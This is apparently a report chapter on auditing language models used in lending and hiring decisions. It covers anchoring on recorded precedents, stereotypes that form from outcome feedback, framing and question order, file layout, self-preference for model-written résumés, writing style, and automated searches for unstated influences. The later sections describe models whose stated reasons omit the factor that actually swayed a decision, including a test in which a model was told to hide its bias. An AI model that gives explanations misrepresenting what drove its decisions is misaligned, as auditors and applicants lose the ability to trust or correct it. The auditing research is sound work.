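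In the second set, the customers had played for 40 minutes to 1.5 hours, so they were entitled to a refund. These cases also led to six refusals when they had no recorded decisions. DeepSeek had approved the request only once without precedents, so the stronger facts could lower the request's chances only slightly. The averages over all 65 requests show the effect much better. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of them.

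| Decision on record | Approved, next to cases that deserve approval | Approved, next to cases that deserve denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| "Deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the record from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the effect was 33 points on the same requests. On a second set of policies, written for invented organisations, the effect was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

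The facts of the other cases had the opposite effect. When the prompt showed no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request about 26 percentage points less often next to strong cases than next to weak ones, and Luna 21 points less often. A customer who has played for three hours may look less deserving next to three others who played for less than two hours.

The two effects partly cancel when the records are correct. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests shown with rightly approved precedents and 28.7% of those shown with rightly denied ones, a difference of about 15 points. An auditor who compared only these two conditions would seriously underestimate how much the precedents influence the model. DeepSeek approved fewer requests even with rightly approved precedents than with no precedents at all.

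### When following precedent is consistent

A model can be right to follow precedent. Steam's policy doesn't define a good reason for a discretionary refund, so three approvals for a missing online mode would be evidence of how the company uses its discretion. People also have a fair claim to the same treatment as others in the same position. Following a precedent is appropriate when the new case shares the facts that justified the earlier decision, but it is anchoring when the recorded decision influences the model more than those facts justify.

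By this standard, the models did some of both. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the decisions recorded for these near-copies moved approval by only 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies of the request itself. DeepSeek therefore gave more weight to decisions on similar cases, as it should, rather than copying any decision it was shown.

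But the highest approval rate in the table, 73.6%, was for cases that the rules would deny and the record falsely showed as approved. A careful clerk would notice that a refund for in-game currency contradicts a written rule and would distrust the record. The clerk might also conclude that the company is more generous than its policy, but the prompt told the model to apply the policy.

The effect of the facts is harder to defend, because a refund policy has no quota and other customers' stronger cases don't weaken this one. Comparing a candidate with stronger ones would be proper if they were competing for a single vacancy. Three people independently judged 40 of the requests under the written rules and then agreed on an answer for each. Strong precedents lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 25 points on requests the three would approve and by 23 points on those they would deny. With about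 20 requests in each group, the true difference between these figures could be more than 20 points in either direction, but the effect clearly isn't limited to requests that should be denied.

An earlier score on the same file should count in the second judgment if it adds new information, for example from an interview that the second reviewer didn't see. If both reviewers read the same résumé, the second opinion is useful mainly because it is independent. Suppose each reviewer's score is typically off by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two scores reduces the typical error to 7.1 points. If the second reviewer moves halfway towards the first score, the average is typically off by 7.9 points, and if the second reviewer copies the first score, it is still off by 10. The two scores would also agree more closely, which would give the employer more confidence in a less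 accurate result.

### How far this applies to credit files

The precedent study covers refunds, claims and similar requests, but no credit decisions. Its setup is much like that of a lender whose policy combines firm limits with discretion and whose software looks up similar files. Such a lender should expect recorded decisions and facts to influence the outcomes of borderline applications, but probably not by the same amounts as in the study.

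Real loan files are rarely near-copies of one another, so the effect of recorded decisions may be closer to 9 points than to 43. The effect of the facts shrank much less when the precedents came from another request, from 29 points to 22, so in lending the strength of the retrieved files could matter more than the decisions on them. The study also concentrated on borderline requests. On requests that DeepSeek always denied without precedents, changing the decisions on another request's near-copies had no detectable effect. Loan files also contain far more detail than the study's short fact sheets. This may reduce the influence of precedents, but nobody has shown that it does.

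Mistakes in the archive are a particular danger. Yao and colleagues randomly reversed a quarter of the stored decisions for the invented organisations, and DeepSeek's decisions on borderline requests moved 18 points in the direction of the errors. When they instead reversed the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 40 points. If a lender has wrongly refused applicants in the past, a model that consults those decisions could wrongly refuse new applicants too.

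A lender can also record whether borrowers repaid. Repayment is better evidence than an old approval, which shows only what the lender decided. However, the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Stereotypes that form from feedback

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested what models learn from this kind of one-sided feedback. They used a hiring game that earlier participants had played. The player recommends people for 40 positions in an invented city, covering 20 jobs such as doctor, lawyer, waiter and cashier. Each position has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and the player knows only the applicants' groups. After each choice, the player learns whether the chosen person was a good fit and earns a point if so. In the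 standard game, every applicant has a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job.

A simple example shows how a stereotype can form anyway. Suppose a recruiter estimates each group's chance of success as doctors with the formula

(successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

and always picks the group with the highest estimate. Every group starts at 1/2. The first doctor happens to be Aima and does well, so the estimate for the Aima rises to 2/3, and the next doctor is Aima too. If the recruiter stays with the Aima whenever there is a tie, another group gets a chance only if Aima failures come to outnumber Aima successes. At a success rate of 90%, the probability that this ever happens to the first group chosen is 1 in 9. Otherwise the recruiter hires Aima doctors forever and never learns that the other groups are just as good.

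After an early success with one group, the recruiter kept hiring from it and tried too few candidates from other groups. The results don't reveal this, because 90% of hires from every group work out. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* describes the same process in people, who may stop looking for equal or better alternatives after one rewarding encounter.

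The models sorted the groups into separate kinds of job more than human players did, and newer and larger models did so more than older and smaller ones. Yildirim (2026) reported in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that OpenAI's o3 had the most severe result of the 15 models in the published version. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past outcomes and so favour whichever group succeeded first.

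The associations did not come from training. When the researchers gave five models only one vacancy at a time, with no earlier results, the combined choices showed little pattern. On an index that rises as each group becomes confined to its own kind of job, GPT-4o scored 0.10 in this test when answering directly, and 0.82 in a full game with success rates that varied by job. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because chance alone raises the index in a game of only 40 hires, but the gap is large.

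Sorting fell when the incentive to explore rose, which supports the explanation. When only 10% of hires succeeded, GPT-4o's choices were close to random assignment. The recruiter in the example would behave similarly, because the first doctor hired would usually fail and the next would come from another group. A bonus that shrank each time a player hired from the same group for the same kind of job reduced sorting to below the level of random assignment in nearly all the models. Appeals to fairness reduced it much less.

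The game probably exaggerates what would happen with real applicants, because it gives the models no information about applicants except their group name. In a version about placing refugees in cities, the index fell by an average of 0.70 when the models also received relevant information (each person's age and education), and by 0.42 when they instead received irrelevant details (hair colour and the shape of a tattoo). Some models continued to sort people by group even with the relevant information. The game also shows at once whether a hire was a success, whereas employers wait months to find out.

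A demographic audit limited to race, sex and other protected characteristics could easily miss a stereotype of this kind, because it would not cover the Tufa or their equivalents in a real system, such as graduates of a particular university or people from one town. A correspondence test would miss it too, because its fresh sessions give the model no results to learn from. Averaging over many runs can also hide it. If the Aima become the doctors in one run and the Reku in the next, each group may end up with a quarter of the medical jobs overall, even though three groups were shut out in every run.

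The risk arises only if the system keeps a record of outcomes, in the conversation, in a memory file or among the cases it retrieves. To test such a system, an auditor can simulate a series of hires with equally able applicants from several universities. In each run, the auditor picks one university at random, assigns the early successes to its applicants, and checks whether applicants from that university get more of the later jobs.

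## The wording of the question and the writing style of the application

Even when a prompt contains no earlier scores or decisions, the wording of the question and the layout of the applicant's data can change the model's decision while the facts stay the same. The writing style of the applicant's statements and summaries can also change it, and applicants may write these themselves or have a model do it.

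### Asking whether to approve or to decline

To test the effect of the question's wording, an auditor submits every loan file twice, asking once whether to approve it and once whether to decline it. A "no" to the second question counts as an approval.

The two sets of decisions may also differ because some models lean towards "yes" or "no" regardless of what the question means. This could partly explain GPT-4's result in the BiasBuster admissions test, where it mostly turned down whatever the question proposed under both wordings. An auditor can check by having the model answer "approve" or "decline" instead of "yes" or "no". If the difference disappears, the answer words were probably the cause.

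A model may also respond as if the question had not changed. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three systems that return choices and probabilities instead of written answers. They asked the systems to choose the better text in each of 1,500 pairs for each of three tasks, which covered jokes, helpful replies and summaries. They then asked the systems to choose the worse text in the same pairs.

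When asked which of two replies was more helpful and which was less helpful, Clef gave the same answer to both questions in 67.7% of pairs. Noise explains little of this, since repeating an unchanged request altered only 3.2% of its choices. When the researchers inferred Clef's preferences from the texts it rejected instead of those it chose, its agreement with human raters fell from 61.9% to 46.1% on replies and from 74.4% to 51.1% on summaries. Its agreement on jokes did not change reliably, and neither did Perplexity's on any task. Clef was comparing texts, not applicants, but an employer that asked a similar system which of two finalists to reject could lose the one it would have hired if it had asked which to hire.

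The wording can also change the result of a demographic audit. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, gave eight small open models questions about social stereotypes in which the right answer was "unknown". On average, the models' bias was twice as large when the question was negative. For Llama-3.1-8B, the negative wording raised the score for stereotypes about disability from 0.9 to 13.1, where zero means no bias. Lim and colleagues also wrote opposite versions of 9,450 yes-or-no decisions about people of stated race and sex, so that "no" became the favourable answer. A lender could do the same in its own audit to measure group gaps under both wordings.

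### Stating a chance of success or a chance of failure

The prompt may also contain facts that can be stated in two ways. If a lender's scoring software estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, the prompt could give that figure or the 20% chance that the applicant won't.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording with 240 scenarios about medical treatment, money, careers and consumer rights. Each scenario gave either the chance of a good outcome or the matching chance of not getting it. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, and the rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

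Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". For a lender that can approve, decline or refer a file to a person, the equivalent would be more refusals and more referrals. If the lender allowed only two answers, the uncertain cases would have to be approved or declined, and reversals might be more common.

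The negative wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points out of 5 when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. If loan decisions follow the same pattern, the wording matters most for applicants with weak prospects. The problem looks fairly easy to reduce, since the share of changed answers in a follow-up test fell from 34.2% to 6.7% when Zhang and colleagues put every probability in the same format.

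Some reported framing effects are much larger, but they may not come from wording alone. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a voting game in which option B is fatal unless about half the voters choose it. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers under the first description and 68.8% under the second. The payoffs are almost the same, but the first description states that people who choose A survive, while the second leaves the reader to work this out. *Framing Matters* (2026) similarly argues that experiments on framing in language models tend to mix it with persuasion or changed facts. An auditor can avoid this by stating every relevant fact in both versions.

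### The order of the questions

A screening prompt may ask several questions in turn, such as whether the applicant has enough experience and then whether to offer an interview. Pollsters have long known that the order of questions can affect the answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him before Al Gore, and 57% did when asked about him after Gore.

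*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports a similar test on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The model answered 18 pairs of questions in both orders, with its first answer kept in the conversation. Kang measured the probability the model gave each answer directly instead of sampling many replies. In 12 of the 18 pairs, reversing the order changed the probability of an answer to at least one question by more than 30 percentage points.

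The equality in the title is a pattern found in human polls. The order of two questions changes how people answer each one, but the chance that a person's two answers disagree stays about the same. In the Gallup poll, that chance was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The model violated the equality in 13 of the 18 pairs.

However, a model can satisfy the equality and still give unstable answers. In one pair of questions, the model gave a 38.7% probability of "yes" to both and 61.3% of "no" to both when question A came first. When question B came first, it answered "no" to both with near certainty. The pair satisfied the equality exactly because the two answers always matched in either order, even though the order changed the probability of "yes" to each question by almost 39 percentage points.

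The audit is weak evidence about the size of order effects in general. In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities were above 99%, so the large shifts were mostly flips from one near-certain answer to another. Arbitrary labels also had a strong influence. The model answered 13 of the pairs with the letters A and B, and when Kang reran these with the letters swapped, whether the equality held changed in four of them. The questions came mainly from opinion surveys, and none concerned hiring or lending. An employer can avoid order effects by asking each question in a separate session, or test for them by reversing the question order on a few hundred applications.

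### The layout of a loan file

Lenders usually keep applicants' data in tables, and software has to turn each row into text before a language model can read it. A row could become a set of labelled fields, a series of short statements ("age is 32, sex is female") or an ordinary sentence ("A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan").

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compared several such layouts on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Ten open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, predicted the outcome of each loan. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false approvals and false refusals. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no language model, on the same kind of records.

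None of the ten models beat the regression when applications were laid out as labelled fields. A few did slightly better than the regression with other layouts. Short statements worked best for one model on the Ghanaian data, and plain lists or text worked best for two finance-trained models on the German data. Full sentences gave Llama-3-70B its best result on the Ghanaian data but did not help consistently. Not all of these differences come from layout, because the researchers also corrected misspelt field names in some versions.

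The effect on gaps between groups is less clear. Azime and colleagues compared how often each model approved the men and women who should have been approved. They report that the short statements and full sentences tended to raise accuracy but widen the gap between the sexes. When the prompt included eight worked examples, some layouts of the Ghanaian data produced gaps of more than 10 percentage points.

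Chance could account for gaps of this size. With labelled fields, the largest gaps for the language models were 16 points on the German data and 17 on the American data. The researchers also tested a program that guessed at random, and its gaps were 38 and 35 points. Each test used only a fifth of the records (200 applicants for the German data), so a few decisions could change the gap a lot. A gap of zero isn't reassuring either, since many of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

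The study therefore shows that layout affects accuracy in these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, but not that any layout is worse for women. A lender can get a more precise answer by running each of its own files through the model in two layouts and counting, separately for men and women, the decisions that change in each direction.

### Résumés written by the model that judges them

Many applicants now have a language model write or polish their résumés, so the model that screens an application may have written part of it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether applicants gain an advantage when the same model does both. They used 2,245 résumés, covering 24 occupations, that people had posted on a résumé-building site before language models were in wide use.

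Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B, each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé. They worked from the rest of the document and had to use 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's, shown in random order, and chose the one it judged stronger.

Their measure of self-preference is a difference between two selection rates:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chose its own text − share in which it chose the other text

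A model that chooses its own summary in 91 pairs out of 100 has a self-preference of 82 percentage points (91 − 9). Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

A model might prefer its own summary because the summary is better, so Xu and colleagues estimated what would remain if the two texts were equally good. They used a regression that takes into account length, word choice, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. It produces a number β, the advantage in log-odds that a text gets from being the model's own, which converts back to the original measure:

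adjusted self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives an adjusted figure of 82%. The five larger models had adjusted figures between 67% and 82%. The figure was 28% for Mistral-7B and 12% for the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The one-billion-parameter version had no detectable preference.

### Whether the model's version is simply better

The regression only partly addresses the objection, because word counts and measures of tone don't capture how informative or convincing a summary is. The researchers therefore also had 18 people each judge 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B chose their own summaries even in pairs where the human judges preferred the applicant's. This evidence is more direct, but only three people judged each pair.

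The two summaries may also contain different facts, which is a harder problem. In one of the researchers' examples, the applicant wrote about wanting a customer service job and being good at solving network problems. GPT-4o's version listed a degree, two languages and experience as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, all taken from the rest of the résumé. The judging model saw only the summaries, and GPT-4o's gave it much more information about the candidate. A recruiter who saw only the summaries might well have made the same choice.

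A second experiment deals with this better by having the models polish the applicant's existing summary instead of writing a new one. They were told to preserve the person's experience and qualifications. Self-preference was generally weaker, but still above 90% for some models. The preference for model-written text over human text therefore doesn't seem to depend on the extra facts.

Whether models favour their *own* writing in particular is less certain. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points and to Llama's by 15.5. Llama had little preference for its own text, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. These differences are small compared with the 67% to 82% measured against human text, so most of that figure probably reflects a preference for language-model writing in general. If so, applicants could gain by using almost any leading model,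 and those who write their own résumés would be at a disadvantage.

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists with three of the models. Each pool had two résumés from each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the judging model. The model had to pick four of the ten résumés. Without bias, it would pick two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. At the top of that range, they would take about 2.5 of the four places. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. Real pools are less uniform, since applicants use different models or none, and those who use a model may differ in other ways.

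### Two remedies for self-preference

Xu and colleagues first tried telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and judge only its quality. They then tried a majority vote among the original model and the two small versions of Llama 3.2, which had little or no self-preference.

| Model | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
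| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The researchers give the range of reductions as 17% to 63%, but the drop from 79% to 23% is a reduction of 71%.

The vote may work mainly by adding noise, though it looks like the better remedy. If the two small models chose at random, they would both disagree with the large model, and so outvote it, a quarter of the time. This would halve any preference, for example from 82% to 41%. It would also halve the large model's advantage over chance in recognising the stronger candidate, so a model that was right 90% of the time would be right only 70% of the time. The small models aren't quite random, and the actual reductions were larger than half, but an employer should still check that the panel can tell good candidates from weak ones before adopting it.

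The instruction is based on the idea that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. But telling a model who wrote a text can make it favour the one labelled as human. Agrawal and Mamidi labelled one text in each pair as human and the other as AI, then swapped the labels. In most of their tests, the "human" label made a text more likely to win. The largest increase was 32 percentage points, when Clef chose between summaries. They tested different systems from the ones that judged the résumés, so the two results don't conflict. But an employer that flags AI-assisted applications in the prompt may add a new bias instead of removing the old one.

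### The same complaint in 36 styles

Applicants who write for themselves also differ in vocabulary, grammar and formality. Priest (*Same Facts, Different Remedy*, 2026) tested whether such differences affect decisions on complaints about banks. The complaints came from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to sound like writers of different ages, places, education levels and social positions. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided whether the bank should do nothing, take corrective action or pay money.

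The main test used 1,000 complaints, rewritten into 72,000 versions. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or better-off writers got slightly more generous outcomes, while urban and rural styles made no detectable difference. In the decision on whether to pay, the largest gap was 0.47 percentage points, for education with GPT-4o-mini. That model awarded money in 8.6% of cases, so the impact ratio was 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold.

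For individual complaints, style mattered more:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that two versions of a complaint get different decisions on payment | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
| Complaints whose 36 versions did not all get the same decision on payment | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |

Both sets of figures can be true because opposite changes cancel in a group average.

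Most of the variation had little to do with the intended style. Priest scored the same texts repeatedly, shuffled the answer options and compared the two models' rewrites of each complaint in each style. In Jev's estimates of how likely payment should be, style effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%. Another 39% came mostly from the particular paraphrase, and 12% from option order and noise. An auditor with only one rewrite per style could easily have mistaken the effect of a particular phrasing for prejudice against a group.

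The decisions did depend on the facts. Adding a documented bank error or making the problem the customer's own fault had 49 to 387 times as much effect as the largest style gap in the same system. Some rewrites also changed facts by mistake. Two other models checked a sample. One flagged 3.3% of rewrites as materially different and the other flagged 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same rewrites. When Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on payments in that sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so these mistakes explain little of the disagreement.

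Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This reduced the education gap by 94% and the gap between high and low social position by 87% in GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed the age and education gaps in Jev. It did not make individual decisions detectably more stable in either system. Rewriting can also remove signs of distress that a bank should notice.

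### Style as a sign of group membership

People learn to write at home, at school and at work, so their writing style reflects their class and education, and often their national origin. A model that scores a certain style higher can therefore disadvantage a group even when the application doesn't state who belongs to it. US employment law does not treat social class or schooling as protected characteristics, but both are unevenly distributed by race and national origin, which it does protect.

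In the complaint study, GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social position were linked more to vocabulary, grammar and politeness than to the complaint's content. The education gap was about six times as large when the style was easy to recognise as when it was ambiguous. But a model rewrote the complaints to imitate these groups, and real writing may be less distinctive or differ in other ways. Priest did not test dialects or the English of people who learned it as a second language, the styles most closely connected with race and national origin. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, a bias that did not appear when race was mentioned explicitly.

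The style may also come from the employer's own software. Some screening systems have one model summarise each résumé and another score the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined what happens when only the name on the résumé changes. The more the evaluative wording of two summaries differed, the more their scores for job fit differed. This link was strongest for wording about how much initiative the candidate takes. Removing names before the scoring stage would not fix this, because the name has already affected the summary. The analysis measures only the size of the differences, so it does not show which group's applicants are disadvantaged.

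Self-preference could also create a disparity between groups if some use language models less than others. Older applicants and those who can't pay for a good model might be at a disadvantage, while applicants writing in a second language might benefit most from having a model polish their text.

A correspondence test will miss all these effects of the applicant's writing, because it changes the name and keeps the text the same. The impact ratio could detect them, but it would not identify style as the cause. A paired test can identify the cause if the auditor rewrites real applications in different styles, with at least two versions of each style, and has people check that the facts are still the same. It is better to base the styles on writing by real applicants from the groups concerned than on a model's imitation of it.

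Whether writing style should count depends on the decision. An employer hiring a press officer has good reason to care how an applicant writes, although a summary that a model may have written is poor evidence of the applicant's own writing. For a warehouse job or a loan, more polished writing probably should not help.

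## Finding influences that nobody listed and the model does not mention

Most of the tests described so far begin when an auditor suspects a particular influence, such as list order or an earlier score, so they miss influences that nobody thinks of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of what to test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes features that might sway a decision, and the software then tests each one. It reports only the features that change decisions but don't appear among the audited model's stated reasons, because a person could notice the others by reading those reasons.

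### How the search works

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the decisions. The researchers had 2,500 invented applications, which software sorted into ten groups of similar ones, picking three from each group. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 applications without seeing any of Claude's decisions and proposed features that might influence a biased reader. For each feature, it gave instructions for adding it to an application and for removing or reversing it.

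This produced 256 features, 65 of which were duplicates. A second model edited the applications to make a pair of versions for each feature, and a third rated samples of the pairs for unintended differences. The ratings eliminated 39 more features and left 152.

Claude then judged the original applications and explained its decisions. The software dropped 68 features that Claude cited in more than 30% of these explanations. It tested the other 84 on the edited pairs, starting with 200 applications and adding more in stages. It dropped 59 of these because Claude cited them in more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed, and another 22 because they had no significant effect. Three features remained. Two were versions of the applicant's ethnicity, and the third was the applicant's religion.

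The software uses McNemar's test for significance. To correct for testing 84 features, it divides the 0.05 threshold by 84 and requires a p-value below about 0.0006. Checking the results after every stage raises the risk of false positives, so the early thresholds are stricter. Halfway through the files, the p-value must be about one in a million. The software also abandons a feature once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. These rules saved about a third of the cost. The full experiment, with seven models and three tasks, cost about $5,000 in fees. For one model, 1,000 files and 100 features, the researchers' estimates add up to between $90 and $550.

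### When a factor counts as unstated

An unstated factor has to meet two conditions:

1. Adding the feature changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
2. The model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

Paraphrasing the feature or stating that it played no part counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not.

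In the main example, two versions of a loan application differ by one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its explanation for the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its explanation for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across all the pairs, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed between versions.

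A model can meet the second condition even if it cites the factor every time the factor changes its decision, because some decisions change through noise. Each model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so a few decisions would have differed even between identical copies. Suppose an auditor adds a sentence to 1,000 files, and 65 decisions change to approval and 35 to refusal. If noise accounts for 35 changes in each direction, the sentence caused only 30 of the 100. A model that cited the sentence in all 30 would have a citation rate of 30%, and the software would still report an unstated factor. The figure of 12.4% therefore doesn't prove that Claude concealed the influence of religion in seven cases out of eight.

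The evidence on ethnicity is much stronger. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude approved applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the decisions that changed. The reported p-value implies that roughly 150 decisions changed, about 120 of them in the minority applicants' favour, so Claude would have cited ethnicity in two or three of the 150.

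One of these pairs concerns a janitor who reports an income of $156,564 and wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude pointed out that janitors rarely earn so much, said the application might be fraudulent and refused the loan. When the application described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to object to it.

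### Results in hiring, lending and admissions

The hiring task used 1,336 pairs of a résumé and a job description for a software role, and the admissions task used 1,500 invented university applications. The table shows the unstated factors in all three tasks. When the software tested a feature in several ways, such as changing the name or the pronouns, the table gives the largest effect.

| Task | Favoured version | Models, with the effect in percentage points |
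| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Female | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.1), Gemma 3 27B (5.0), QwQ-32B (3.7), GPT-4.1 (3.0), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.9) |
| Hiring | Black | QwQ-32B (5.1), Claude Sonnet 4 (3.7), GPT-4.1 (3.4), Gemma 3 12B (3.3), Grok 4.1 Fast (3.1) |
| Hiring | Fluent in Spanish | QwQ-32B (4.0) |
| Loans | Female | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.8), QwQ-32B (2.2), Gemma 3 12B (2.1), Grok 4.1 Fast (2.1), GPT-4.1 (1.7) |
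| Loans | Proficient in English | Gemma 3 27B (4.8), Gemma 3 12B (3.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.1) |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B (4.4), Gemma 3 12B (3.3) |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 (6.0), QwQ-32B (2.2) |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 (3.7) |
| Admissions | Female | QwQ-32B (6.0), Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.3), GPT-4.1 (2.7) |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | Gemma 3 12B (5.8), Gemma 3 27B (5.1), Claude Sonnet 4 (4.6), GPT-4.1 (2.9) |

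Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had already found both patterns by hand on the same résumés, which suggests that the search works. All seven models have since been superseded, and newer ones may not behave this way. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic effects in five more recent models.

Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal tone are the new findings, and a conventional demographic audit would not have tested any of them. These findings also seem to depend on the task. In a hiring test, formal tone had no significant effect. English proficiency had a very large effect of 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its explanations, so it was not an unstated factor there. A lender can't assume that the influences found in someone else's hiring audit will also apply to its loan decisions.

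If a model is missing from a row, the feature may still have affected it. Usually, the software dropped the feature because the model cited it too often. Some of the cited influences were far larger than anything in the table. An address in the employer's city, rather than in a distant country, raised the interview rate by 20 points, and evidence of willingness to learn raised it by 18. The models always gave these as reasons, but an employer still has to decide whether it wants them to count that much.

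### What else the edits changed

The result depends on the quality of the edits, which can change more than the intended feature. Making a résumé longer usually adds achievements, and replacing an elite university with a community college can also replace a bachelor's degree with a lesser qualification. The quality check removed both features. Across the three tasks, it removed 235 of 556 features, including 167 of 257 in hiring.

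Some edits seem to have passed screening even though they changed more than the intended trait. In the published example of formal tone, an applicant with a credit score of 743 wants $73,937 for a holiday. The casual version says he wants to relax and have some great times, and the formal version describes a much-needed break with his family. Gemma 3 27B refused the casual version and approved the formal one, but the formal version also mentions a family and suggests a need.

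The edit for Spanish fluency had a similar problem, since it could add experience of translating documents as well as the language. In the published pair, QwQ-32B named bilingualism among the candidate's strengths, one of the minority of cases in which it cited the feature. To find out whether the models valued languages in general, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French and German made little difference, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. None of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suspect that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, but Spanish is also more useful than French or German to many American employers, which could produce the same pattern.

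The grading model agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 explanations. Its errors were mostly citations that the humans did not see, so the search misses unstated factors more often than it wrongly flags them. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants and hide the reason, the search detected 34 of 40 such biases. It correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model had been told to disclose.

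Repeating the search gives similar but not identical lists. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, it found an effect of gender every time, of English proficiency and formal tone four times, and of minority ethnicity twice. No run contradicted another. But a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has no effect. The researchers wrote three new sets of edits for nine hiring features and tested them on all the résumés. The edits shifted decisions by 0.2 to 2.6 points for the four features that had counted as unstated factors, and by 0.9 to 3.1 points for the five that had not, such as willingness to relocate.

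The effects in the main results averaged 3.4 points, and 17 of the 52 confidence intervals include zero. The evidence is stronger than that count suggests, because the method used to calculate the intervals ignores the pairing and makes them wider than necessary.

### A longer list is still a list

The search can test only the influences that the proposing model suggests. It also edits one application at a time, so it would not detect that a model favours whoever comes first in a list. An employer still needs the tests for position, anchoring and framing, and can add influences it suspects to the software's list.

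Automated searches also need a correction for the number of attempts. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for stereotypes in everyday choices, such as whether to text a childcare provider or use its online portal. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views, and found 506 situations in which its choices differed between groups. If a situation showed no significant difference, the software could try up to three new ones, and the researchers did not adjust the p-values for these retries. With four attempts at the 5% level, a topic with no real difference has up to a 19% chance of producing a false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴). A preliminary screen probably lowered this figure. Alexander and colleagues present the results as cases found, not as an estimate of how common such differences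 are. An employer could use such a search for ideas, but should retest every finding on new files.

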